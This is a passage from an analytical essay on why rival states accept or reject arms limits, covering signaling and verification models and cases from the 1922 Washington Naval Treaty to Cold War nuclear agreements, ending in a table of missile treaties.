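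Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B is trustworthy and will hold back, and a 50 per cent chance that B is untrustworthy and will defect. At those odds, A should defect. B then withdraws some of its tanks from the border. If 90 per cent of trustworthy states would do this but only 30 per cent of untrustworthy ones, A's confidence that B is trustworthy rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent, and A should hold back. If both kinds of state were equally likely to withdraw the tanks, A would learn nothing. A very dangerous gesture would be convincing, but hardly any state would risk it.

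Kydd applies his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million without waiting for NATO to do the same. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested Kydd's model in a laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted, with a qualification about how often cooperation occurred. The result counts against the offensive realist view that states must always assume the worst, although people in a laboratory are not risking their country's survival.

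Signals of trustworthiness probably work least well where trust matters most. A state that expects cheating to bring a decisive victory will make large sacrifices to win its rival's confidence, so those sacrifices no longer distinguish it from a trustworthy state. A rising power's restraint can also mislead, because it may last only until the state is strong enough to abandon it.

### Holding out for better terms

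A deal is easier to enforce when states care more about the future (a high d), but Fearon argues that this can also make the deal harder to reach. Both states would nearly always prefer any of several possible treaties to no treaty, and each wants the one that favours it. In his model, two states choose between two such deals, and each waits for the other to give in, though both are worse off while there is no agreement. States that care more about the future have more reason to wait, since they expect to live with the terms for longer and a year's delay matters less to them.

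In the slowest of the outcomes that the model allows, the average wait is

g/(r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − g))

where g is the difference between the better and the worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement, and r is the rate at which the states discount the future (a low r corresponds to a high d). If g is 1 and each state loses 5 a year, states that discount the future by 10 per cent a year will take one year on average. If they discount it by only 2 per cent, they will take five. Fearon admits that the result depends partly on there being only two deals. When states can offer any compromise and know each other's costs, most bargaining models predict immediate agreement. When they are unsure of each other's costs, delay can return, because holding out is how a state shows that it can afford to.

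Fearon's main example is the arms race of the 1950s. Moscow rejected inspections on its territory, and the Truman and Eisenhower administrations said that disarmament would be unenforceable without them. But Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. Fearon takes this to mean that Washington accepted a costly race because it expected better terms later. Matthew Evangelista, whose research Fearon draws on, thinks the two sides were deadlocked because most American officials preferred the risks of the race to any agreement they could imagine. On either account, inspections alone would not have produced a treaty.

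Fearon also points out that states seldom bargain seriously over agreements they think nobody could enforce. Studies of actual negotiations therefore leave out the cases in which fear of cheating prevented any talks, which biases their frequent finding that diplomats argued about terms and worried little about cheating. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise thinks one has to ask when adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to enforce what they sign.

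### The price of being inspected

When secrecy makes cheating tempting, inspection is the obvious remedy. But Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal information useful to an attacker. They use this "transparency-security trade-off" to explain why states so seldom let rivals inspect them, even though both sides could save the cost of an arms race.

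In their model, state B may arm in secret, and state A may respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming too. Under a closed deal, A relies on its own spies and satellites. Under an open deal, B also cooperates, for instance by admitting inspectors. A deal has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency.** A must be likely enough to catch B that B would rather comply.
- **Security.** What A learns must not give it such an advantage that it would rather attack or outbuild B than keep the deal.

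A simplified version of their condition shows how much monitoring is needed. Suppose a secret programme costs B 1 per period and has a 10 per cent chance of success, and that success is worth 40 to B and immediately obvious to A. B's expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3. Avoiding conflict saves the two states 10, and A can offer B up to that amount for complying. B loses this reward if the programme succeeds or if A detects it. If A detects an unsuccessful programme with probability t, B's expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9t), so B will comply if t is at least about 22 per cent. If success is worth 80, the expected gain is 7 and t must be at least about 67 per cent.

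Now suppose inspections with more than a 50 per cent chance of detection would reveal the location of B's air defences, and that A would then prefer to attack. If success is worth 40, a deal is possible because the states can choose any level of monitoring between 22 and 50 per cent. If success is worth 80, no deal is possible because A would need a chance of detection above 50 per cent, which B could not safely accept.

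Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is always possible when inspection reveals nothing of military value beyond whether B is cheating, even if cheating would be decisive and A could respond only slowly. The earlier result about permanent victory differs because the cheater there gained a head start by acting in secret. If A sees the cheating at once, B's breakout goes exactly as it would have gone without a deal, and both states have saved money in the meantime. The argument depends on A being able to respond as well as it could have without the deal, which may not be true if A has dismissed its engineers and closed its factories.

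The severity of the trade-off between verification and secrecy depends on the weapon and the country. A small weapon requires more intrusive inspections if a state can make it quickly or if it resembles a civilian product. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs is easier to check than a ban on turning that material into bombs, which a state can do in small facilities on its military bases. Inspectors also learn less new information in a country with a free press and privately owned factories than in one where the army runs the relevant sites and keeps other secrets there.

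### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory in three very different settings, starting with the attempt to disarm Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them when sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm the suspension from outside, since Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Thorough inspections would have had to include Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes and also guarded his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

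Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. There is strong evidence that Saddam feared inspections because they could endanger his regime. Coe and Vaynman's further claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off is harder to accept, because the United States was already trying to remove Saddam and might not have been satisfied with his disarmament.

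Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could easily count, but failed to limit armies and air forces. A civilian aircraft factory could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly expand its army. Allied officials had closely supervised German disarmament after 1919, so inspection was feasible, and France wanted something similar for any general agreement. Britain refused because it feared that inspectors would expose gaps in its defence preparations, along with other secrets. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. British ministers also feared that France would lose faith in Britain's 1925 promise at Locarno to defend it against Germany.

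Another explanation, based on Jervis's theory, is that states limited the weapons they considered offensive. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in the British and American records they examined. Delegations argued about which weapons were offensive but never agreed on a definition, and each tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

In a 1951 estimate, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Fearon recounts that when Averell Harriman, an American diplomat, assured the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese."

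Coe and Vaynman compare two failed Cold War negotiations with two later successes on similar weapons. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both sides' numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspections that Moscow rejected and American officials privately disliked. By 1972 the two governments could count missile silos and submarines by satellite, and they signed the SALT I agreement without inspections. They limited launchers rather than missiles because satellites could see only the launchers. Monitoring was not the only difference between the two cases, however. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that the 1964 freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons.

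The other comparison is with medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night to evade satellites. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded the right to inspect any site at any time. American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right at secret American sites. In the second round of talks, American engineers designed a sensor for the gate of a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. It measured just enough of each missile through its canister to tell the two apart, without revealing other details. The United States knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations, but both sides accepted inspections and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

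Soviet politics had changed too. In 1986 the head of the General Staff warned the Politburo that foreign inspectors in Europe would see how disorganised Soviet divisions were. The politicians overruled him because they had come to think the army was protecting itself from embarrassment rather than the country from danger. The sensor and Gorbachev's new leadership arrived in the same period, so we cannot tell from this case how much either would have achieved alone.

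The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the cases matter, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending. Fearon and Evangelista offer good evidence that American leaders in the 1950s would have rejected a deal for other reasons. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply by treaty. That is true only if the rival will concede superiority, and a dispute over such terms can delay a deal for years.

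### What better monitoring can change

Satellites avoid the trade-off because they take the same pictures whether or not there is a treaty, so a government that signs a closed deal gives its rival no new access. Coe and Vaynman suspect this is one reason most arms control agreements date from the later twentieth century. Sensors such as the one at the missile factory help by checking a single fact about a site and recording as little else as possible. A neutral inspectorate could do the same by reporting only whether a state complies, if both sides trusted it to report honestly and to keep out spies. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq had trouble keeping spies out.

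Satellites make it easier to verify limits on things that are large, slow to build and visible from above. Satellite images cannot show what is inside a factory or what a dual-use plant will make next month. Software is even harder to observe from outside, so a limit on AI would probably depend on some form of inspection. States may therefore limit the things they can count and keep competing in the rest.

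Better monitoring also shortens only part of the delay before punishment. If satellites cut the time to detect a violation from five periods to one, but the other state needs six more to rebuild its own programme, the total delay is still seven periods, and the deal fails with d at 0.9. A state can shorten the rebuilding time by keeping its engineers and factories ready, although its rival may see those preparations as a plan to break out.

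Monitoring also cannot make a state want an agreement. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Dulles supported the plan mainly to relieve public and allied pressure for arms control while the United States continued the arms race. Because the United States was doing well in that race, he would have had reason to wait for better terms even if Moscow had accepted.

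## Why did the naval powers stop building battleships in 1922, and why did the limits end?

The United States, Britain and Japan stopped building battleships because each preferred a limited fleet to an arms race that would be very expensive and might still leave it less safe. The limits ended because many Japanese admirals had never accepted Japan's share, and by 1934 they had won out over the politicians who had accepted it. Governments had tried twice before to suspend competition in weapons, with less success.

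### Balloons and the naval holiday

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Armies had used balloons only on a small scale, and people could only guess what aircraft would be able to do, so governments gave up little by agreeing. The agreement, which the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes as *Declaration (IV,1)*, applied only in a war between states that had joined it.

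The moratorium expired in September 1905. According to a historical note in *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, a page in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, flying had advanced by the time governments returned to The Hague in 1907, and the great powers had become more cautious about giving it up. Diplomats drafted a renewal to last until a third peace conference, but among the great powers only Britain and the United States ratified it, while France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and Austria-Hungary stayed out. The third conference never met, so the renewal is formally still in force, although it did not restrain the air forces of either world war. The great powers had accepted a moratorium when they thought they were giving up very little, and most of them refused once aircraft looked useful.

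Winston Churchill's "naval holiday" was a proposed pause in building warships that Britain and Germany were already buying in quantity. He became First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the British navy, in October 1911. In the race that began in 1908, Britain had launched 29 capital ships (battleships and the faster battle cruisers) and Germany 17. In March 1912 Churchill told Parliament that Britain would build two ships for every one that Germany added to its plans, but that if Germany skipped the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would skip its five. He repeated the offer twice in 1913, this time proposing that Germany skip two ships and Britain four, and estimated that a pause would save Germany £6 million and Britain £12 million over three years.

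The first offer would have made Britain's lead two ships smaller than under the two countries' existing plans, so a simple count of relative gains cannot explain Germany's refusal. The naval historian John H. Maurer (2014) finds other reasons. German leaders wanted a political understanding with Britain before they would discuss limits. Admiral Tirpitz, the navy secretary, saw the fleet as protection against a hostile Britain and would not trade it away. He also feared that Churchill's speeches would encourage his opponents in the German parliament, where the Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had become the largest party.

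Churchill had domestic reasons for persisting. Many in his Liberal Party hated naval spending, and a German refusal would help him defend his budget. British diplomats mostly disliked the idea because they did not trust Germany to negotiate honestly.

Germany preferred a naval race to a limit that left Britain clearly ahead, and Britain would not accept any other kind of limit, so the two were close to deadlock. Maurer thinks Germany's leaders misjudged their own interests, because their fleet drove Britain towards Germany's enemies.

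### What the three powers feared in 1921

A new naval arms race began after the First World War. The United States was building a large fleet that Congress had approved in 1916, and Japan planned eight new battleships and eight new battle cruisers in response. Britain had unilaterally cancelled three capital ships at the end of the war, hoping the United States would slow down too. It did not, and by early 1921 the British government was reluctantly preparing to build again.

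The United States could best afford a naval race, and President Warren Harding wanted a bigger navy. Congress did not want to pay for it and passed Senator William Borah's resolution asking the president to negotiate cuts with Britain and Japan. Harding therefore looked for an offer that would help him whether or not the two countries accepted it. Maurer's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, in The National Interest, quotes Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who dined with Harding a month before the conference and expected both countries to refuse. Harding could then have blamed them and asked Congress for the ships. His motives were partly domestic, but American planners also worried about Japan's expansion in Asia and its twenty-year-old alliance with Britain.

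Britain owed the United States a large war debt, and its economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921. Admiral Jellicoe, sent to survey the empire's naval needs, had recommended a separate Pacific fleet of 16 capital ships that would cost £14 million a year to run. The Admiralty's own projections showed that the United States could stay ahead in an all-out naval race. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, feared that such a race would badly damage relations with the United States, as the earlier race had with Germany.

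Japan's naval budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending, and its economy was contracting. The navy minister, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, had designed the building programme himself, but as early as 1919 he told a parliamentary committee that Japan could not compete with the United States.

So the payoff for mutual racing, P, was very low for Britain and Japan. Each would have spent more than it could easily afford and might still have finished behind the Americans.

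### The bargain

The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, surprised the delegates by naming the ships each country should scrap or stop building. Five powers signed a treaty on 6 February 1922. Its text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the official American collection Foreign Relations of the United States.

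| Power | Capital ships kept at first | Ceiling for capital ships (tons) | Ceiling for aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ceilings limited the United States, Britain and Japan to capital ships in the ratio 5:5:3. The parties agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years, apart from listed exceptions such as two ships for Britain and a few later ones for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The United States, Britain and Japan had to get rid of all the capital ships the treaty did not let them keep, including unfinished ones. They had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make these ships unfit for combat, and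 eighteen months to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets.

The treaty required no inspections. Each power only had to tell the others the names, dimensions and building dates of its replacement ships. This was enough because battleships were easy to count, as Coe and Vaynman point out.

The hardest dispute was over Japan's share. The Japanese navy insisted on 70 per cent of American strength, and Hughes offered 60. According to Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), Japanese officers had obtained American war plans and concluded that the US Navy wanted an advantage of at least 1.5 to 1 before it would send its fleet across the Pacific. Japan's 70 per cent would have held the Americans just below that threshold, at 1.43 to 1, while 60 per cent would put them above it, at 1.67 to 1. If both navies believed this, no ratio could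 make both of them comfortable.

Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 per cent in return for an agreement that the three powers would not build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong, Formosa and other Japanese islands, but not Hawaii, nor Singapore, which lay west of the treaty's boundary at 110 degrees east. Without strong bases in the western Pacific, an American fleet would have struggled to fight there at the start of a war, even with five ships to Japan's three. Hughes gave up little, because he believed Congress would never pay for such bases.

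In Jervis's terms, the ban on fortifications shifted the balance towards defence. It made Japan safer near home without making Hawaii or California less safe, which a change in the ratio could not have done. The conference also dealt with some of the quarrels behind the race. Britain and Japan replaced their alliance with a treaty that included the United States and France, and nine powers signed an agreement on China. Germany had asked for a political settlement before naval limits, whereas the governments in Washington negotiated both together.

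American codebreakers helped Hughes in the bargaining. A small secret bureau under Herbert Yardley was reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. On 2 December 1921 it decoded one, sent four days earlier, that authorised the Japanese delegates to accept 5:5:3 if pressed. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later, according to the US Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, which warns that the story may be only 80 per cent true.

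However, Asada finds that Kato Tomosaburo decided to accept Hughes's proposal almost as soon as he heard it. If so, Yardley's work did not create the agreement, though it probably spared Hughes from offering a compromise between 60 and 70 per cent. For the United States, the decoded telegrams removed much of the uncertainty that Fearon thinks can prolong bargaining.

Japan still won the right to keep the *Mutsu*, a powerful new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap, so the Americans and the British each added two modern ships to their fleets.

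### The race moves to other ships

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a country could build, which encouraged all the navies to build large cruisers. It also did not limit the number of destroyers or submarines, because France refused. France resented having the same share of battleships as Italy and wanted to make up for it with smaller vessels. Japan also used smaller vessels to offset its limit of 60 per cent of British or American battleship tonnage.

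The United States and Japan also considerably improved the battleships they had kept, and the British complained that the American changes broke the rules. A limit on the number of ships was easy to check, but it did not prevent disputes about their quality.

The treaty also limited aircraft carriers, but it left navies plenty of room to build more. It even let each power make two large carriers out of capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped. Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga* this way, and in 1941 both carried aircraft to Pearl Harbor, where battleships were the main targets. The political scientist Hedley Bull, whom Ernest May cites in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, argued that the battleship limits had stimulated work on carriers and submarines. They probably did, although aircraft were improving quickly and navies would have wanted carriers anyway.

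Maurer argues in his chapter of the volume that the cruiser race of the 1920s was much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race the treaty had prevented. Before the treaty, Britain had been designing a new class of ships larger than the *Hood*, which displaced over 40,000 tons.

Agreeing on further limits was still difficult. At Geneva in 1927, Britain wanted more cruisers than the United States to protect its long trade routes, and the talks failed. President Herbert Hoover and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, settled the dispute at London in 1930. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy refused to join them. In the treaty's first article, the parties also agreed not to start any replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of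 Naval Armament*).

The London treaty closed the largest gap in the Washington system, but the Japanese government had to overrule its naval staff to sign it. Each extension of the limits gave the treaty's opponents in Tokyo another grievance.

### Why Japan left

Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief naval expert in the Japanese delegation of 1921, opposed the 60 per cent ratio throughout. He argued that the United States could turn its industry to building warships once a war began, so Japan needed a strong fleet in advance. He also thought a sovereign country was entitled to equality. When Japan accepted the ratio, a witness saw him in tears, shouting, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now."

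Kato Tomosaburo was powerful enough to silence Kato Kanji, but Tomosaburo died in August 1923. By then Kanji was vice-chief of the naval staff. A new defence policy adopted that February named the United States as the main enemy of both the army and the navy and called a clash inevitable. The treaty had also hurt the careers of young officers. In 1922 the naval academy admitted fewer than a fifth as many students as the year before.

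The treaty's opponents in Japan then gained strength. Chinese nationalism alarmed the army, which seized Manchuria in 1931, and the Great Depression radicalised the country's politics. In December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty when its first term ran out at the end of 1936. Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister, continued to oppose large increases in military spending until rebellious soldiers murdered him in February 1936. Japan then built the *Yamato* class, the most powerful battleships in the world when they joined the fleet.

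Japan withdrew openly, as the treaty allowed, so better monitoring would not have saved the limits. The threat that other powers would build too could not save them either, because the Japanese navy's leaders wanted an arms race.

A naval race may not have served Japan, because the United States was still far richer and, without limits, Japan could expect its fleet to fall further behind the American one. Kato Tomosaburo had seen that a treaty which held Japan to 60 per cent also held the Americans back. A defensive realist would call the withdrawal a mistake, and Mearsheimer describes imperial Japan as reckless by that standard. But the ratio was tolerable only for a government that meant to avoid war with the United States. Once Japan's leaders wanted an empire in China that might lead to such a war, they also wanted a more favourable balance at sea.

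### Did the limits change anything?

Some writers think the treaty only recorded what would have happened anyway. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that it followed the political direction the United States, Britain and Japan had already taken. Bruce Berkowitz, whom Maurer quotes, goes further, suggesting that the treaty may have been irrelevant because voters would not have paid for the ships.

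The ratio matched the ships afloat. Japan kept 301,320 tons of capital ships and the United States 500,650 tons, so Japan began with almost exactly 60 per cent of the American tonnage. But the ships under construction would have given the United States the strongest battle fleet by the mid-1920s. Maurer also notes that talks between Britain and the United States had failed twice in 1919. Before Hughes spoke, most participants expected any deal to let the Americans finish their programme, and the British expected to build eight to twelve new ships in reply. The existing balance made 5:5:3 easier to accept, but someone still had to persuade three governments to freeze it.

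Others argue that the treaty harmed the countries that obeyed it. Goldstein and Maurer write in their introduction that Britain and the United States rearmed too slowly in the 1930s because of the limits. The historian Corelli Barnett calls the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history". He thinks Britain should have kept its alliance with Japan and built more ships.

If Britain would not have built the ships anyway, the treaty did not deprive it of them, so the treaty cannot have been both irrelevant and harmful in this way. The evidence on whether Britain would have built them is mixed. Costlow notes that in 1919 the British government told its armed forces to assume there would be no great war for ten years, so it was already making cuts before the conference met. Yet by early 1921 it was prepared to resume building if it could not get an agreement. If it had resumed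 building, Japan and the United States would probably have built more too, and Britain might have had a larger fleet without being any safer.

The damage to industry is harder to dismiss. Admiral Beatty, the head of the British navy, warned in 1921 that a ten-year pause would leave Britain's shipyards unable to build modern battleships when it ended. The treaty let a country replace a battleship after twenty years and start work on the new one after seventeen, which implies about three years for construction. Two years' notice of termination was therefore too short to build a battleship in response, even if the yards were ready, and the rules barred countries from starting one before the treaty expired.

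## Why did nuclear rivals limit some weapons and tests but not others?

Nuclear rivals mostly accepted limits that they could check from a distance and that left each side another way to stay safe. They usually failed to agree when one side had to make a large concession before it could see the other's, or when checking meant admitting inspectors it regarded as spies. A government might hide a bomb, a small underground explosion or extra warheads inside a missile far more easily than a navy could hide a battleship.

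### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium supplies to factories. The authority's inspectors could go anywhere, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

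Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. Moscow also wanted to keep its veto.

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and hand over its own programme while the United States still had bombs. If Washington then refused to give them up, Moscow would have exposed its mines and factories for nothing. Even if Washington kept its word, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists had yet to build one. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making its own. Stalin had in fact ordered a crash programme to build them in August 1945. Each government asked the other to risk S, the payoff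 for holding back alone.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan for international control of atomic energy in December 1946 by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, however, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Small, matched steps might have reduced the risk for both sides. But Stalin probably wanted a bomb on any terms, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to trade it away. If so, the two governments were in deadlock, and a better sequence of steps would not have saved the plan.

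### From the moratorium to the Partial Test Ban

Tests were easier to limit than bombs because explosions leave evidence. Tests also became unpopular after March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb spread fallout over inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and people in many countries began to demand a halt to testing.

The Soviet Union announced a halt to nuclear testing in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain, which were about to begin their own, went ahead. That summer, scientists from both blocs meeting in Geneva concluded that a network of about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions down to about five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year once treaty talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, then stopped as well.

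The talks stuck on underground tests. A small underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and new American data suggested that the scientists in Geneva had been too optimistic about telling the two apart. In 1959 American physicists pointed out that a country could also muffle the shock by setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. In theory this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a five-kiloton explosion would look like one of about 17 tons. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union was offering three.

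The testing moratorium rested only on public statements. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than fifty tests by early November, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. Such a series takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have been getting ready while their diplomats were still negotiating. The United States tested underground within about two weeks, but it needed until April 1962 to begin a large series in the atmosphere.

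Critics of moratoria still cite this episode, which shows that a rival can use a pause to prepare a breakout. But the breakout gained the Soviet Union little, because the United States still had far more bombers and long-range missiles and could also resume testing. The two governments were soon negotiating again.

In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on banning underground tests and agreed on the rest in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. The treaty needed no inspectors, because aircraft can collect radioactive dust thousands of kilometres from a test, which is how the United States had discovered the first Soviet bomb. In October 1963, the United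 States also launched its first satellites to watch for explosions in space.

The underground exception made the treaty easier to check and cheating less attractive. A state that can learn almost as much from legal underground tests gains very little by testing illegally in the air. If T, the payoff from cheating, is 3.2 instead of 5, with R=3 and P=1 as before, the weight a state must give to the next period for the deal to hold drops from 0.5 to about 0.09, so even a very impatient government will comply.

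However, the exception also meant that the treaty did little to slow the arms race. About 800 of the 1,030 American nuclear tests were underground. The American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued and that the country stayed ready to resume tests in the atmosphere, so that it could respond faster to another Soviet breakout.

Limits on underground tests came later and were harder to agree on. A 1974 treaty capped these tests at 150 kilotons, but arguments over Soviet cheating were still holding it up in the US Senate during the Reagan years, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

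### Why limit a defence?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted weapons that could only shoot down incoming missiles. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack would destroy 90 per cent of the victim's. The victim would still have 100, enough to destroy the attacker's cities, so neither side dares to attack first.

If each country now gets a defence that can stop 100 warheads, the attacker can stop the whole retaliation. The victim's defence helps it little, because it stops only 100 of the many hundreds of warheads in the first strike. The defence therefore mainly helps whoever attacks first, and in a crisis both governments know this. Either side can restore its ability to retaliate by building more warheads. But if a first strike destroys 90 per cent of them, it must build 1,000 more to be sure that 100 more survive, so both sides would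 spend heavily and be no safer than before.

This reasoning took time to spread. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, presented it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who thought it strange to object to weapons that saved lives. Five years later the Soviet government signed the ABM Treaty. It may have accepted the argument, or simply feared that the United States would use its technology to win a race in defences. Maurer found that American officials had mixed motives too.

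The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let each country defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, while the United States chose a site in North Dakota and shut it down in 1976 after a few months of operation. The treaty also banned nationwide defences and the development of interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

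Satellites could check most of the limits in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because a national missile defence requires enormous radars that take years to build. In 1983 the United States spotted an illegal Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. American officials had objected for six years without leaving the treaty. They could wait because one unfinished radar did not endanger the United States.

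In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left in June 2002. He argued that the Cold War was over and that the treaty stopped the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea, which might soon have a few long-range missiles. Russia was also too poor at the time to respond with a large build-up. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, but he and Bush still signed a treaty in May 2002 to cut their countries' deployed warheads.

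The immediate arms race that some had predicted when the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not happen. But in 2018 Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defences, including a gliding warhead and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and said that they were Russia's answer to the withdrawal. Since withdrawing, the United States has built only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than the treaty allowed at its one permitted site. But Russian planners have to consider what the United States might build in twenty years, and the treaty had set a limit on that.

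### Keeping other countries out

Hostile governments can also agree on limits that fall mainly on other countries. In the 1960s neither superpower wanted more countries to have the bomb. Moscow was most worried about West Germany, and Washington feared that a small war between new nuclear states could draw it in. Both worried about China, enough that American officials sounded out Moscow about joint action against China's nuclear programme.

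The United States and the Soviet Union together wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It recognises five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to make them. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the nuclear powers agree to negotiate towards an end to the arms race.

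The treaty was an easy bargain for the superpowers. Neither gave up any warheads, and because both gained against third countries, neither had much reason to worry about which of them gained more, as Snidal's point about relative gains suggests. Inspections were needed only for other countries' reactors, so the treaty did not expose the superpowers' military secrets to each other.

Countries without the bomb also had selfish reasons to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that could build one might still prefer that neither it nor its neighbours did, provided someone checked that the neighbours were complying. Many relied on an American or Soviet promise of protection, and some joined under pressure from their protector.

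In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Of these, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty doesn't fully explain the low number, because alliances and the cost of a bomb also held countries back. It does show that bitter rivals can cooperate for decades to limit the spread of a technology, but it is weaker evidence that they will accept limits on it themselves.

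### What the limits on missiles and warheads stopped

Later agreements limited the superpowers' own arsenals. Each one shifted competition to whatever it left out, as the Washington treaty had shifted naval competition to cruisers.

| Agreement | What it limited | What it left free | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Warheads per missile, bombers | Ran out in 1977, though both sides kept to it |
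| INF Treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The same missiles on ships and aircraft, and other countries' missiles | The United States left in August 2019 |
| New START (2010) | Deployed long-range warheads, and their missiles and bombers | Stored warheads, shorter-range weapons | Expired in February 2026 |

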